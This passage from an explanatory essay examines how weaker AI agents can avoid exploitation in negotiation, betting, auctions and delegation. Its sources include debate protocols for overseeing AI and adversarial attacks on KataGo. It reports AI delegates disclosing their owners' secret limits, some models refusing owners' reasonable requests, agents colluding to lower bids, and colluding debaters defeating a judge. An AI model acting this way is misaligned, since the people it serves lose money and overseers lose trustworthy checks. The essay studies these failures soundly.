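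Letting a model reason for longer had less effect. Zhang and colleagues found that larger budgets of reasoning tokens, the units of text a model writes while thinking, did not reliably improve results. Liang and Xu found that more reasoning effort led GPT-5.2 to agree sooner but left the split unchanged. Their test provides little evidence about unequal agents, however, because GPT-5.2 was apparently playing a copy of itself at the same setting, and an advantage that both sides have is unlikely to change the split.

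Extra computation seems to help more when software directs how the agent uses it. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) added steps in which a model tracked both sides' interests and planned each round. When two copies of the same model negotiated a job offer, these steps raised their joint gain from 0.80 to 0.90 of the maximum possible for Claude Opus 4.5, but only from 0.96 to 0.97 for GPT-5. When different models played each other, all with the extra steps, the gaps between them narrowed. This fits the view that the weaker models had lacked a procedure that the stronger ones already carried out on their own.

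GPT-5 also bargained with business students at the end of a negotiation course. It took 60.3% of the surplus when the only issue was the price of a property. In a hiring negotiation with seven issues, the students took 53.8%, which was not significantly more than half. The most capable party in one kind of bargaining may therefore have no advantage in another.

### Computing power in board games

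Board games allow a cleaner measurement because researchers can train copies of one program with different amounts of computation and count wins. Jones (2021) did this with Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The programs used AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself and uses a neural network to guide its search through future moves. Performance at a fixed amount of computation fell predictably as the board grew. A program could also make up for less training by searching more during play.

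As *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarizes the result, a program's Elo rating rose in proportion to the logarithm of its training computation, at the same rate on every board size. Elo ratings translate into odds of winning, so this relationship implies that a program trained with computation C_A beats one trained with C_B with probability

C_A^k / (C_A^k + C_B^k)

where k depends on how fast ratings rise. If k were 1, a program with twice its opponent's training computation would win two games in three, and one with ten times as much would win ten in eleven.

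In Hex, a player with even a modest advantage in computing wins more games, because nothing is hidden and unpredictability can't make up for bad moves. In matching pennies between finite automata, by contrast, coin tosses protect the weaker player unless its counterparty has exponentially more states.

The relationship may not extend to harder games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago, but the published ratings of AlphaZero and its predecessor in Go, chess and shogi fell well below the curve predicted from those small games. Both the relationship and the best neural network size for a given amount of training may differ between games.

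#### Beating a stronger Go program

A high rating doesn't show how well a program will do against an opponent trained specifically to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) demonstrated this with KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. The researchers trained an adversary through games against KataGo. The adversary learned to steer games into cyclic positions, in which a group of stones forms a ring and KataGo misjudges whether the group is safe.

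Training the strongest adversary of this kind took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6%, won 94% of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move. These figures include the computation used to run KataGo as a practice opponent. The adversary therefore gained most from access to the program it was attacking, an advantage separate from computing power. Once someone has found the attack, human experts can also carry it out, so using it doesn't require a large computer.

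KataGo's developers then added such positions to its training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), the new versions held up well against the original adversary, but a further-trained adversary won 47% of its games against a version from May 2023. Another won 56% against a version from May 2024, even with KataGo examining 65,536 positions per move. More training and sixteen times as much search made the attack harder but did not remove the weakness.

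Go is a zero-sum game with no hidden information, so an agent that played it perfectly could publish its program without risk. KataGo's losses show that its mistakes, though rare in ordinary games, were common enough to exploit in positions an opponent could reach on purpose. An agent that misprices 1% of its cases is similarly exploitable when the counterparty chooses the cases.

### What the experiments can show about guarantees

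These experiments don't test the formal guarantees, because none of the agents was built to satisfy any of them. Haiku's lower prices, for example, are not evidence against exponential weights, because Haiku wasn't using that algorithm. Most of the negotiations were also one-off events that the agents did not remember afterwards, whereas regret and calibration are measured over many rounds.

The experiments measure average results against particular counterparties, so they don't guarantee how an agent would do against the most damaging one. Most of the counterparties were general-purpose models not trained to exploit a specific opponent. Miceli-Barone and colleagues instead trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its profit as a seller, with an untrained copy as the buyer. One of their two training methods pushed the average price above the buyer's own limit, so the buyer lost money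 on the average deal. The two models were the same size, and each training run took at most 192 hours of processor time. A determined counterparty could therefore probably take more from a language-model agent than the differences of a few percent in ordinary matches suggest. It might also profit from the contradictory prices that such models quote in separate conversations, which bargaining tests don't measure.

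An ordinary program could prevent some of the losses. The buyer knew its limit, so the program could check each offer against that limit before the agent accepts. The agent would then not take a loss on any deal, however much the counterparty could compute. Liang and Xu's weaker agents were told to reject unprofitable contracts and still accepted many, which suggests that telling a model to respect a limit is much less reliable than enforcing it in software.

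Such a check does not secure a good share of the gains. If the owner of the folding bicycle had set a minimum of $30, Haiku's sale at $38 would have passed, although another agent got $65 from the same buyer. An agent's share may depend more on what it can commit to or on the market's rules than on how much it computes.

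## What a weaker agent can do besides computing more

An agent that computes less than its counterparty can still choose the terms of the deal. It can charge for the risk that the other side knows more, ask for proof, pick a market where extra computation gives no advantage, or send a stronger agent in its place.

### Two prices instead of one

The agent in the hard-bit bet buys and sells at the same price. In 1991 the statistician Peter Walley proposed a theory in which an agent states two prices for each share. The lower prevision is the most it will pay, and the upper prevision is the least it will accept. Traders call the gap between them the bid-ask spread. An agent whose single price would be 0.5 might buy at 0.49 and sell at 0.51 if the share depends on a coin it has tossed thousands of times, or buy at 0.1 and sell at 0.9 if it knows nothing about the share.

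Under Walley's condition, which Dragonevskiy restates, an agent avoids sure loss if and only if at least one probability distribution puts every claim's expected value between the agent's buying and selling prices for that claim. An agent that both buys and sells bets at 0.5 on each horse in a three-horse race can be made to lose money whichever horse wins. If it buys at 0.3 and sells at 0.5, a probability of 1/3 for each horse fits between the prices, so no set of bets guarantees the counterparty a profit.

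A spread can also protect an agent whose prices are inconsistent. The model that trades at 0.6 when a question is formal and at 0.4 when it is casual could instead buy at 0.1 below those prices and sell at 0.1 above them. The counterparty could then do no better than buy at 0.5 with the casual wording and sell at 0.5 with the formal wording, which earns nothing.

#### Trading with people who know more

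A spread helps against better-informed traders only if other people trade too. Suppose 10% of the traders who approach the agent can factor the product in the hard-bit bet. The rest buy or sell with equal probability for reasons unrelated to the digit, such as offsetting another risk. If the agent buys at 0.45 and sells at 0.55, it loses 0.45 per share to those who can factor and gains 0.05 per share on average from the others. Over 10,000 one-share trades, it loses 450 and gains 450 on average. At a single price of 0.5, it would lose 500. The economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom used a model of this kind in 1985 to explain why dealers quote spreads.

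The spread drives away some of the ordinary traders who pay for it. Suppose the benefit that an ordinary trader gets from a trade is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. At prices of 0.45 and 0.55, a quarter of them leave, and the agent loses money again. To break even, it has to widen the spread to about 0.424 and 0.576, which drives away 38% of them. If more than about 11% of the traders who approach can factor, no spread earns the agent enough from the others to cover its losses.

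The agent also has to guess how many of the traders it faces are informed. If all of them can factor, an agent that quotes 0.45 and 0.55 loses 4,500 over 10,000 rounds. Its only remedy is to stop trading, which a low-regret agent learns to do from its results.

### An offer as evidence

The selling price of 0.55 is also the probability that the digit is 1, given that somebody wants to buy. When the digit is 1, the 10% of traders who can factor all want to buy, along with half of the other 90%, for a total of 55%. When it is 0, only 45% want to buy. The agent should therefore set its selling price as if it had already received an offer to buy.

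If everyone trades only for profit, this reasoning stops all trade. Someone who can't factor has no reason to pay more than 0.5, so an offer of 0.55 shows that the buyer can factor and that the digit is 1. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general result of this kind in 1982. If traders start with the same beliefs and have nothing else to gain from trading, private information can't create a trade that they all strictly prefer and all know to be acceptable to everyone.

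Their theorem assumes traders who draw every conclusion from what they know, which bounded agents can't do. They can still ask why the other side wants a bet before accepting it. An agent that is too suspicious will miss good trades, though. Someone eager to buy a bicycle may simply want to ride it, and a seller who refuses because of that eagerness loses a good sale. The other side's eagerness is a reason for suspicion to the extent that the item is worth the same to both sides.

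### Asking for proof

A counterparty that has factored the product can prove it by showing the two primes. The agent can check them by multiplying them and running a fast primality test on each. The agent then knows the digit, so a counterparty that wants to win the bet won't offer this proof. Proof is more useful to an agent that buys answers, such as a delivery schedule or a piece of code, and doesn't want to pay for a wrong one.

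Many answers have no short proof of this kind. For example, nobody knows a short proof for the number of ways to satisfy a long list of conditions. An agent can often check such answers with an interactive proof, in which it asks the prover a series of random questions.

#### The sum-check protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the sum-check protocol around 1990. It lets a weak verifier check the sum of a polynomial over all combinations of zeros and ones. Consider

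g(x, y) = x²y + 2x + 3y

The four combinations give 0, 2, 3 and 6. The prover claims that they add up to 11, and the agent checks the claim without adding them. Both sides keep only remainders after division by 101.

1. The prover sends a polynomial in x alone, which should equal g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). Here it is x² + 4x + 3. The agent checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11.
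2. The agent picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and substitutes it for x. The polynomial gives 48, so the prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) is 48.
3. The prover sends g(5, y), which is 28y + 10. The agent checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 10 and 38, add up to 48.
4. The agent picks another random number, say 7, for y. The polynomial gives 206, which leaves a remainder of 4. The agent calculates g(5, 7) itself, also gets 4, and accepts.

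Suppose the prover had said 12. The true polynomial would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a false one, such as x² + 5x + 3. At 5, this gives 53 instead of 48, which commits the prover to a second false statement. Its next polynomial has to be false too, and the agent catches it by calculating g(5, 7) itself. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree on at most two of the 101 numbers, and two of degree 1 on at most one, so a lying prover escapes detection with probability at most 3/101. With a 20-digit prime in place of 101, the chance is negligible.

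With 50 variables, the sum has about a quadrillion terms, but the agent needs only 50 rounds and one calculation of g. Adi Shamir extended the technique to every problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. The guarantee holds whatever the prover can compute, as long as it can't predict the agent's random numbers. A prover that knew the agent would choose 0 for x could get the agent to accept 12, because the false polynomial and the true one are equal at 0.

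The agent must be able to write its question as an exact calculation, which rules out questions such as whether a research report is convincing.

#### Two competing provers

A second prover that wants to expose the first can make the first one's claims much easier to check. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the idea of a weak verifier with rival provers, one of them honest, to work by Uriel Feige and colleagues, and reports that one later protocol is in commercial use. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge.

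*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a debate the judge has to read. In cross-examination, Alice writes down the result of every operation in a long calculation, and Bob points to one result that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, that result and the operation's two inputs. If Alice's final answer is false, at least one of her results must be wrong, and an honest Bob can point to it. For a calculation with a billion operations, the judge reads about 33 bits. The paper proves that, for every problem efficient debate can settle, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

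These results on debate assume that both debaters are all-powerful. With real debaters, Alice might break a false claim into many parts without either her or Bob being able to find the part that contains the error. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, avoid this problem for arguments that don't depend on any single part. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If Bob shows that a few errors among the sub-claims could too easily overturn the claim, Alice loses. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random to examine further. They repeat this to a fixed depth, and then the judge decides the last sub-claim directly.

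Suppose a claim is true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them meet this standard. If the claim is false, she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can then check one paper at random from her two thirds and have at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of catching a misreport. If she had said 50 papers out of 99, a single error would overturn the claim and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so the protocol forbids arguments this sensitive to error.

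Li and colleagues measure sensitivity by ρ, which is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. Over d levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, he needs about 290 repetitions for a 99% chance of catching it, whereas a full tree with 99 branches at each level would have 970,299 final sub-claims. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Their guarantee covers each question separately, while the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) holds only on average over many questions.

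Bob doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false, so a weak agent could play his part itself, at least when the sub-claims combine in a way as simple as a majority vote and the agent can judge the final ones. But many sound arguments are sensitive, including any long proof in which every step matters. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better. In protocols that rely on the second debater to find errors, the judge has no protection if the debaters collude.

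### Rules that make extra computation useless

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the agent values an item at 10. If the highest rival bid is 7, any bid above 7 wins at a price of 7. If the highest rival bid is 12, the agent can win only by paying 12. A bid of 10 wins exactly when winning is worthwhile, so the agent could not do better by forecasting its rivals' bids. Economists call a rule strategy-proof when reporting your true value is always at least as good as reporting any other. If the winner paid its own bid instead, the agent would have to bid below 10 to profit, and bidders that predicted their rivals more accurately would do better.

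This argument requires private values, meaning that the item's worth to the agent doesn't depend on what others know. Shares in the hard bit don't meet this condition. Suppose two agents that can't factor each bid 0.5 against one that can. When the digit is 1, the stronger agent bids 1 and wins the share for 0.5. When the digit is 0, it bids 0, and one of the weaker agents pays 0.5 for a worthless share.

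Repetition also undermines the argument. A seller that sees an honest bid of 10 today can refuse to sell for less than 9.99 tomorrow. A seller that already knows the agent's value can get the same price today with a fake rival bid. Bidders can also collude. If the only two bidders have values of 10 and 8, the second can agree to bid 0, and the seller gets nothing instead of 8. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), language-model agents in a repeated bidding game lowered their bids together after researchers told them to signal cooperation with low bids and punish rivals that exploited them.

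#### Tests with language models

A rule can protect an agent only if the agent follows the right strategy. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran second-price auctions with three bidders, whose values ranged from $0 to $49. They compared sealed bids with a clock auction, in which the price rises and each bidder decides at every step whether to stay. The last bidder left pays the price at which the final rival dropped out. The table gives the average bid minus the bidder's value, in dollars.

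| Model | Sealed bids | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

Some sealed bids were $10 to $20 away from the bidder's value. An ascending clock auction makes the safe choice easier to see. While the price is below the agent's value, leaving earns nothing, and staying in until the price reaches that value can't lose money. Adding a table of possible payoffs to the prompt roughly halved the errors, while prompts to plan ahead or think about opponents made bidding worse overall. These results come from old models, and Zhu and colleagues found that more capable ones already bid close to their true values.

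*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested two Llama models in sealed second-price auctions. With each model, the bidder with the highest value won all 30 auctions. The larger model's winning bid always equaled its true value. The smaller model's did so only once, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100 for an item it valued at 90. These errors probably cost it little, because any bid above the runner-up's wins at the same price.

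They also had agents divide two goods, with each agent preferring a different one. Fixed formats for offers and acceptances raised the average joint gain from 68% to 76% of the maximum for the smaller model, and from 71% to 84% for the larger. Software that blocked messages that broke the rules made results less variable but did not consistently raise the average. Liang and Xu, however, found that structured offers lowered efficiency at every level of model capability, to 92.8% overall, and did not remove the main differences in how models divided the surplus. Neither test shows that fixed formats protect a weak agent from a strong one.

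Other rules give similarly mixed results. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had agents match applicants with places, such as jobs or schools. Central matching rules generally gave more stable and efficient results than free negotiation, but one strategy-proof rule did not always produce more honest reports than a rule without that property. According to *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), markets where language-model agents post both buying and selling offers approach the competitive price less well than markets of people do. The relatively even results in treaty bargaining suggest that the kind of game can matter too.

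### Sending a stronger agent

An owner can also delegate the deal to an agent as capable as the counterparty's. The two sides are then evenly matched, but the delegate may be more capable than the owner, which leads to what economists call the principal-agent problem. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) divides this problem into adverse selection, where the delegate hides what kind of agent it is before the owner chooses it, and moral hazard, where the owner can't see what the delegate does afterwards.

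*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that an owner needs little trust when results are easy to check, as with a mathematical proof. Negotiations are harder to check because the owner sees the final price but not the price a more loyal or skillful delegate would have obtained. In Project Deal, the owners of weaker agents did not seem to notice that they got worse deals.

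Delegates can fail without hidden aims, because developers train language models to help whoever is talking to them. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, give the example of an agent selling a used car for an owner who would accept $12,000 and has told it to keep that secret. The buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price, and the agent reveals it. The buyer then offers $11,500, and the agent accepts and adds that the owner seems motivated to sell.

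In a test of 13 models on 36 such tasks, under three sets of instructions, nine models failed their owners in fewer than 20% of cases. Three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing the owner's own reasonable requests. Loyalty instructions and further training reduced one kind of failure but increased the other. Newer models can still leak information. For example, *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints in a rental negotiation.

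In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) measured how much an owner loses from such a disclosure. The counterparty was a program that, once it learned the owner's limit, offered exactly that amount and refused to change its offer. A simple rule-based delegate captured 70% of the available surplus on average, but none when one sentence disclosing the limit was added. In one test, a company offered a $140 credit on a bill. The language model acting for the customer asked for $165 but mentioned that it needed at least $145, and it got $145.

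Across 17 open-weight models, the share of negotiations that ended correctly with no breach of duty ranged from 6% to 75%, and 48% of all agreements involved at least one breach. The models had up to 120 billion parameters and used little or no reasoning, so stronger delegates may do better. The counterparty was also harsher than current language models, though it reasonably represents an optimizer.

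Liu tested safeguards on only one model. Software that blocked unauthorized agreements removed nearly all of them but did nothing about disclosures. An owner could give the limit only to the software that checks each deal, so that the delegate would have no limit to reveal. A patient counterparty could still find the limit by improving its offer a little at a time until the software approved one.

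## Coherence or bounded loss as the standard for a trustworthy agent

Suppose an owner with $10,000 can choose between two agents to trade the money. One agent is certain that a shipment will arrive on Friday, so it sets a price of $1 for a share that pays $1 if the shipment arrives and a price of zero for a share that pays $1 if it doesn't. These prices are coherent. A counterparty who knows that the ship never left port sells the agent 10,000 shares of the first kind at $1 each, and the owner loses all $10,000.

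The other agent runs two markets on whether the same shipment will arrive, and carelessly opens one at a price of 0.6 and the other at 0.4. Both use the logarithmic rule with b = 100. A counterparty can buy about 41 shares in the cheaper market and sell them in the more expensive one for a sure profit of about $4. But nobody can take more than about $143 from the two markets together, whether or not the shipment arrives.

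Only the agent that lost $10,000 passes a test of coherence. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, the philosopher Alan Hájek points out that a sure loss can be the better financial choice, since losing a penny for certain is preferable to a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. Comparing the two agents is a little unfair to coherence, because the owner could also have limited the coherent agent's stakes. An agent can meet both standards, so the question is how much trust each justifies by itself.

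### The case for coherence

A tester can check coherence before anyone knows the outcomes, and Andrews extends this advantage from probabilities to preferences. The tester asks an agent to divide a budget among goods at several sets of prices. If the agent chose basket A when it could have afforded basket B, it must not choose B at other prices where A costs less than B. The same rule applies to longer chains of choices. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices pass this test if and only if they fit some utility function in which more is better.

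Andrews also cites a 2025 work in which Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper observe that language models' incoherent probabilities and circular preferences are directly exploitable. Dutch books exploit the probabilities and money pumps exploit the preferences. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small fee for each swap and end up holding what it started with.

Coherence also applies to a single decision, whereas regret and calibration are measured over many rounds. If a conclusion follows from ten premises and a coherent agent assigns each premise a probability of 0.99, it must assign the conclusion at least 0.9. This result goes back to the philosopher Ernest Adams, and Dragonevskiy builds on it. Someone about to act on an agent's advice can check the agent's probabilities immediately. If the agent assigns 0.99 to each premise but 0.7 to the conclusion, at least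 one of the eleven probabilities has to change.

The agent could also have foreseen the losses that coherence rules out. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz describes the bookie in these arguments as someone "who doesn't know more than the agent herself". The agent could in principle find the flaw just by thinking, which is not true of the agent that loses on the hard bit. Some philosophers, following Ramsey, think the lost money only dramatizes the real fault, which is that the agent values the same thing differently under different descriptions. This fault is serious in an adviser even if nobody bets, because whoever words the question can influence the answer.

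It is less clear that every language model should be coherent. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that the requirement applies to models fine-tuned for truthfulness, but not always to models that only predict text. Andrews recommends testing a model within one role at a time. Hájek reports David Christensen's observation that a husband and wife can disagree, and so be jointly open to a Dutch book, without either being irrational. A model that plays a forecaster in one session and a salesperson in another may be more like the couple than like one confused person. Still, an owner who pays for the losses from both sessions has a reason to want the model to be consistent across them.

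### Logical omniscience and degrees of incoherence

Full coherence can be a waste of effort. In a 1967 paper, *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, Ian Hacking considers a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory of personal probability, the person would have to compute the digit, even if that cost more than the prize. I. J. Good had already proposed a weaker condition for limited reasoners in 1950, and Hacking proposed another, under which people need to be certain only of the logical truths they know. But a condition this weak doesn't determine what price an agent should put on the hard bit. Coherence is therefore either too strict for a bounded agent or too weak to guide it on the questions where stronger counterparties have the advantage.

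Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel reply that bounded agents should be approximately coherent. In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek summarizes Staffel's argument that incoherent probabilities can always be moved toward coherence in some way that is guaranteed to make them more accurate and less open to Dutch books. Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain 0.5. Lowering both by 0.1 reduces the total squared error by 0.02 whether or not it rains. But not every correction is guaranteed to help. Lowering only the probability of rain, to 0.5, also makes the agent coherent, but if it rains, the total squared error rises from 0.34 to 0.50.

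The philosopher Boris Babic objects that comparisons between incoherent agents depend too much on luck. Rare news is one possible source of that luck. Suppose an agent prices a rare event at 0.01, but prices "the event happens and the market rises" and "the event happens and the market doesn't rise" at 0.009 each. A counterparty can make a sure profit of just under 0.003 per unit staked. If the event then happens and the agent updates by Bayes' rule, it prices a rise and no rise at 0.9 each, and the sure profit increases to 0.4. An auditor who tested the agent before the event would have found it almost perfectly coherent.

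Coherence can also worsen the decisions of an agent with little time. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* gives the example of a buyer who chooses the cheaper of two cars unless the prices differ by less than $1,000, in which case they choose the safer one.

| | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A** | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| **Car B** | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| **Car C** | $17,800 | 1 star |

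The buyer picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, a cycle that a money pump could exploit. A buyer who always took the cheapest car would avoid such cycles, but would accept a one-star car to save $800. Weighing price and safety together would avoid both problems, but would require more thought about every purchase.

### Refusing the last bet

A Dutch book works only if the agent accepts every bet in it. Suppose an agent has bought a share for 0.6, and a counterparty asks to buy it back for 0.4. If the agent checks its holdings, it will see that selling would lock in a loss of 0.2, and it can refuse. Hájek notes that Dutch book arguments rely on a "package principle" that a set of bets is worth the sum of what each bet is worth alone. An agent that judges each offer in light of the bets it already holds doesn't follow this principle and can avoid sure losses without correcting its prices.

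But this defense requires the agent to share a record of its trades across all its sessions and to spot the inconsistency in time, which is hard when many claims are linked. Hájek also observes that most people rightly believe there are no such bookies in their neighborhood. An agent that quotes prices to strangers can't assume this, because traders on Polymarket look for inconsistent prices to profit from.

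### Whether exploitability implies expected utility

Writers on AI safety have often made the larger claim that an agent will pursue strategies that are plainly worse for it than some alternative unless it acts as if it were maximizing expected utility, which is the value of each outcome weighted by its probability. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows this. Dutch book arguments constrain an agent's probabilities, but not its preferences. The best-known theorem about preferences, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, derives expected utility from four axioms and does not refer to exploitation.

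One of these axioms, completeness, requires that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley gives the example of an agent that has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, even if someone adds a dollar to the egg. A counterparty might get the agent to swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, leaving it a dollar poorer. But the agent can prevent this by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Thornley argues that an agent that knows which trades are coming and plans ahead can follow this policy without acting against its preferences.

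Johan Gustafsson defends the axioms in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He argues that some money pumps work even on agents that use foresight, and that sticking to a plan creates its own problems. Thornley replies that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness.

None of this affects de Finetti's theorem about prices. If Thornley is right, though, an auditor should not treat gaps in an agent's preferences as proof that others can exploit it. The policy requires memory, so an agent that forgets between sessions what it has turned down can still lose the dollar.

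### The case for bounded loss

An agent can limit its losses with very little computation. Exponential weights and market-making rules with a fixed maximum loss don't require the agent to work out everything that follows from its beliefs, and their limits on losses hold however much the counterparty can compute.

The limits also hold if the agent's beliefs are bad. An owner could use exponential weights to choose in each round whether to follow a language model's trading advice or decline the trade. If the stakes and feedback match those of the hard-bit bet with sealed orders, the same limit on expected losses applies, even if the model contradicts itself or assigns probability 1 to false claims. The limit also holds if the counterparty writes the advice, as long as it can't predict the algorithm's random draws.

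An outsider can't verify a regret bound as easily as coherence. A few hundred questions can reveal incoherent prices, but a regret bound is a theorem about a program, so the owner has to know that the agent runs that program.

### What low regret leaves open

Low regret means only that the agent did nearly as well as the best action on a list someone chose. It therefore prevents large losses only if the list includes a safe action, and many games have no such action.

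The guarantee also takes time to become useful. With 1,000 strategies, the bound for exponential weights exceeds the largest possible regret until about round 28. If as much as $1 million is at stake in each round, the agent could fall $27 million short of the best fixed strategy before the bound rules out any level of regret.

Uneven stakes make this worse, because the bound grows with the largest payoff range. Suppose an agent makes 9,999 decisions with $1 at stake and one with $10,000 at stake. Using the larger range for every decision gives a bound of about $1.7 million. Only $19,999 is at stake in total, so the bound does not rule out losing the full $10,000 on the most important decision.

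The owner of a company usually sells it only once, so the agent can't learn from early mistakes. Coherence does apply to a single sale, but it would not have stopped the agent that bet $10,000 on the shipment. For choices like these, a fixed limit on the stakes, or proof of the claim the choice depends on, protects the owner better than either standard.

An optimizer can also steer an agent that has only low regret. Low swap regret prevents this, but takes more rounds and more computation to achieve.

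### Using the two standards together

Reason and colleagues call incoherence "a warning rather than a verdict". They studied models that choose which data to collect next, using several formulas that would always agree if the models were coherent. For every approximate model they tested, the formulas disagreed on a substantial share of decisions, but the harm this did depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were.

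If a trading agent fails a coherence test, its owner knows that some of its prices are wrong, but not how much money the errors will lose. If it passes, the owner still has no reason to give it more money. A loss limit is the better basis for deciding how much to risk, provided it covers everything the agent does, not just one market at a time.

The table compares the standards. A finite-time bound applies after a known number of rounds, rather than only in the long run.

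| Standard | Counterparties covered | Quantity bounded | Finite-time? | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing every bet | All | All losses | Yes | Every possible gain |
| Coherence | All, if both sides agree on what is possible | Sure loss | Yes, even for one decision | Checking is NP-complete in general |
| Coherence among at most k claims | Those who combine at most k claims | Sure loss | Yes | Checking takes polynomial time for fixed k |
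| Separate buying and selling prices that avoid sure loss | All, if both sides agree on what is possible | Sure loss | Yes | Trades lost to the spread |
| Market maker with a fixed maximum loss | All | Total loss in each market | Yes | Prices move with every trade, and limits add up across markets |
| Low regret | All that can't predict the current random draw | Shortfall from the best fixed action | Yes | Fresh randomness and a running total for each action |
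| Low policy regret | Those who react only to the last few rounds | Shortfall from the best fixed action, allowing for reactions | Yes | Slower learning |
| Low swap regret | Optimizers with any computing power | Gain from replacing actions, and so an optimizer's excess over its Stackelberg value | Yes | More rounds, and k² weights for k actions in the standard method |
| Low profile swap regret | Optimizers, in games with private information or several moves | An optimizer's excess over its Stackelberg value | Yes | Auditors may have no efficient way to measure it |
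| Unpredictable play in zero-sum games | Automata that are not exponentially larger, or efficient programs if one-way functions exist | Average loss relative to the game's value | Mostly long-run | Stored random bits or a secret seed |
| Calibration | All that can't see the current forecast | Gap between stated and observed frequencies | Yes, but slowly | Randomized forecasts, with no protection from better-informed bettors |
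| Multicalibration | Those whose staking rules belong to a chosen class | Average profit of each rule | Yes | A predictor larger than the rules, and a search that can be hard |
| Outcome indistinguishability | Distinguishers in a chosen class | Success in telling real outcomes from predicted ones | Yes | A predictor that grows steeply with the distinguisher's access |
| Logical induction | Traders that run in polynomial time | Rules out unlimited profit at limited risk | No | Impractical running time and unlimited early losses |
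| Bounded inductive rationality | All, if the agent always has a safe option it can recognize | Average loss relative to the safe option | Not in general, but yes for the auction method | More computing time than its hypotheses, and slow learning |
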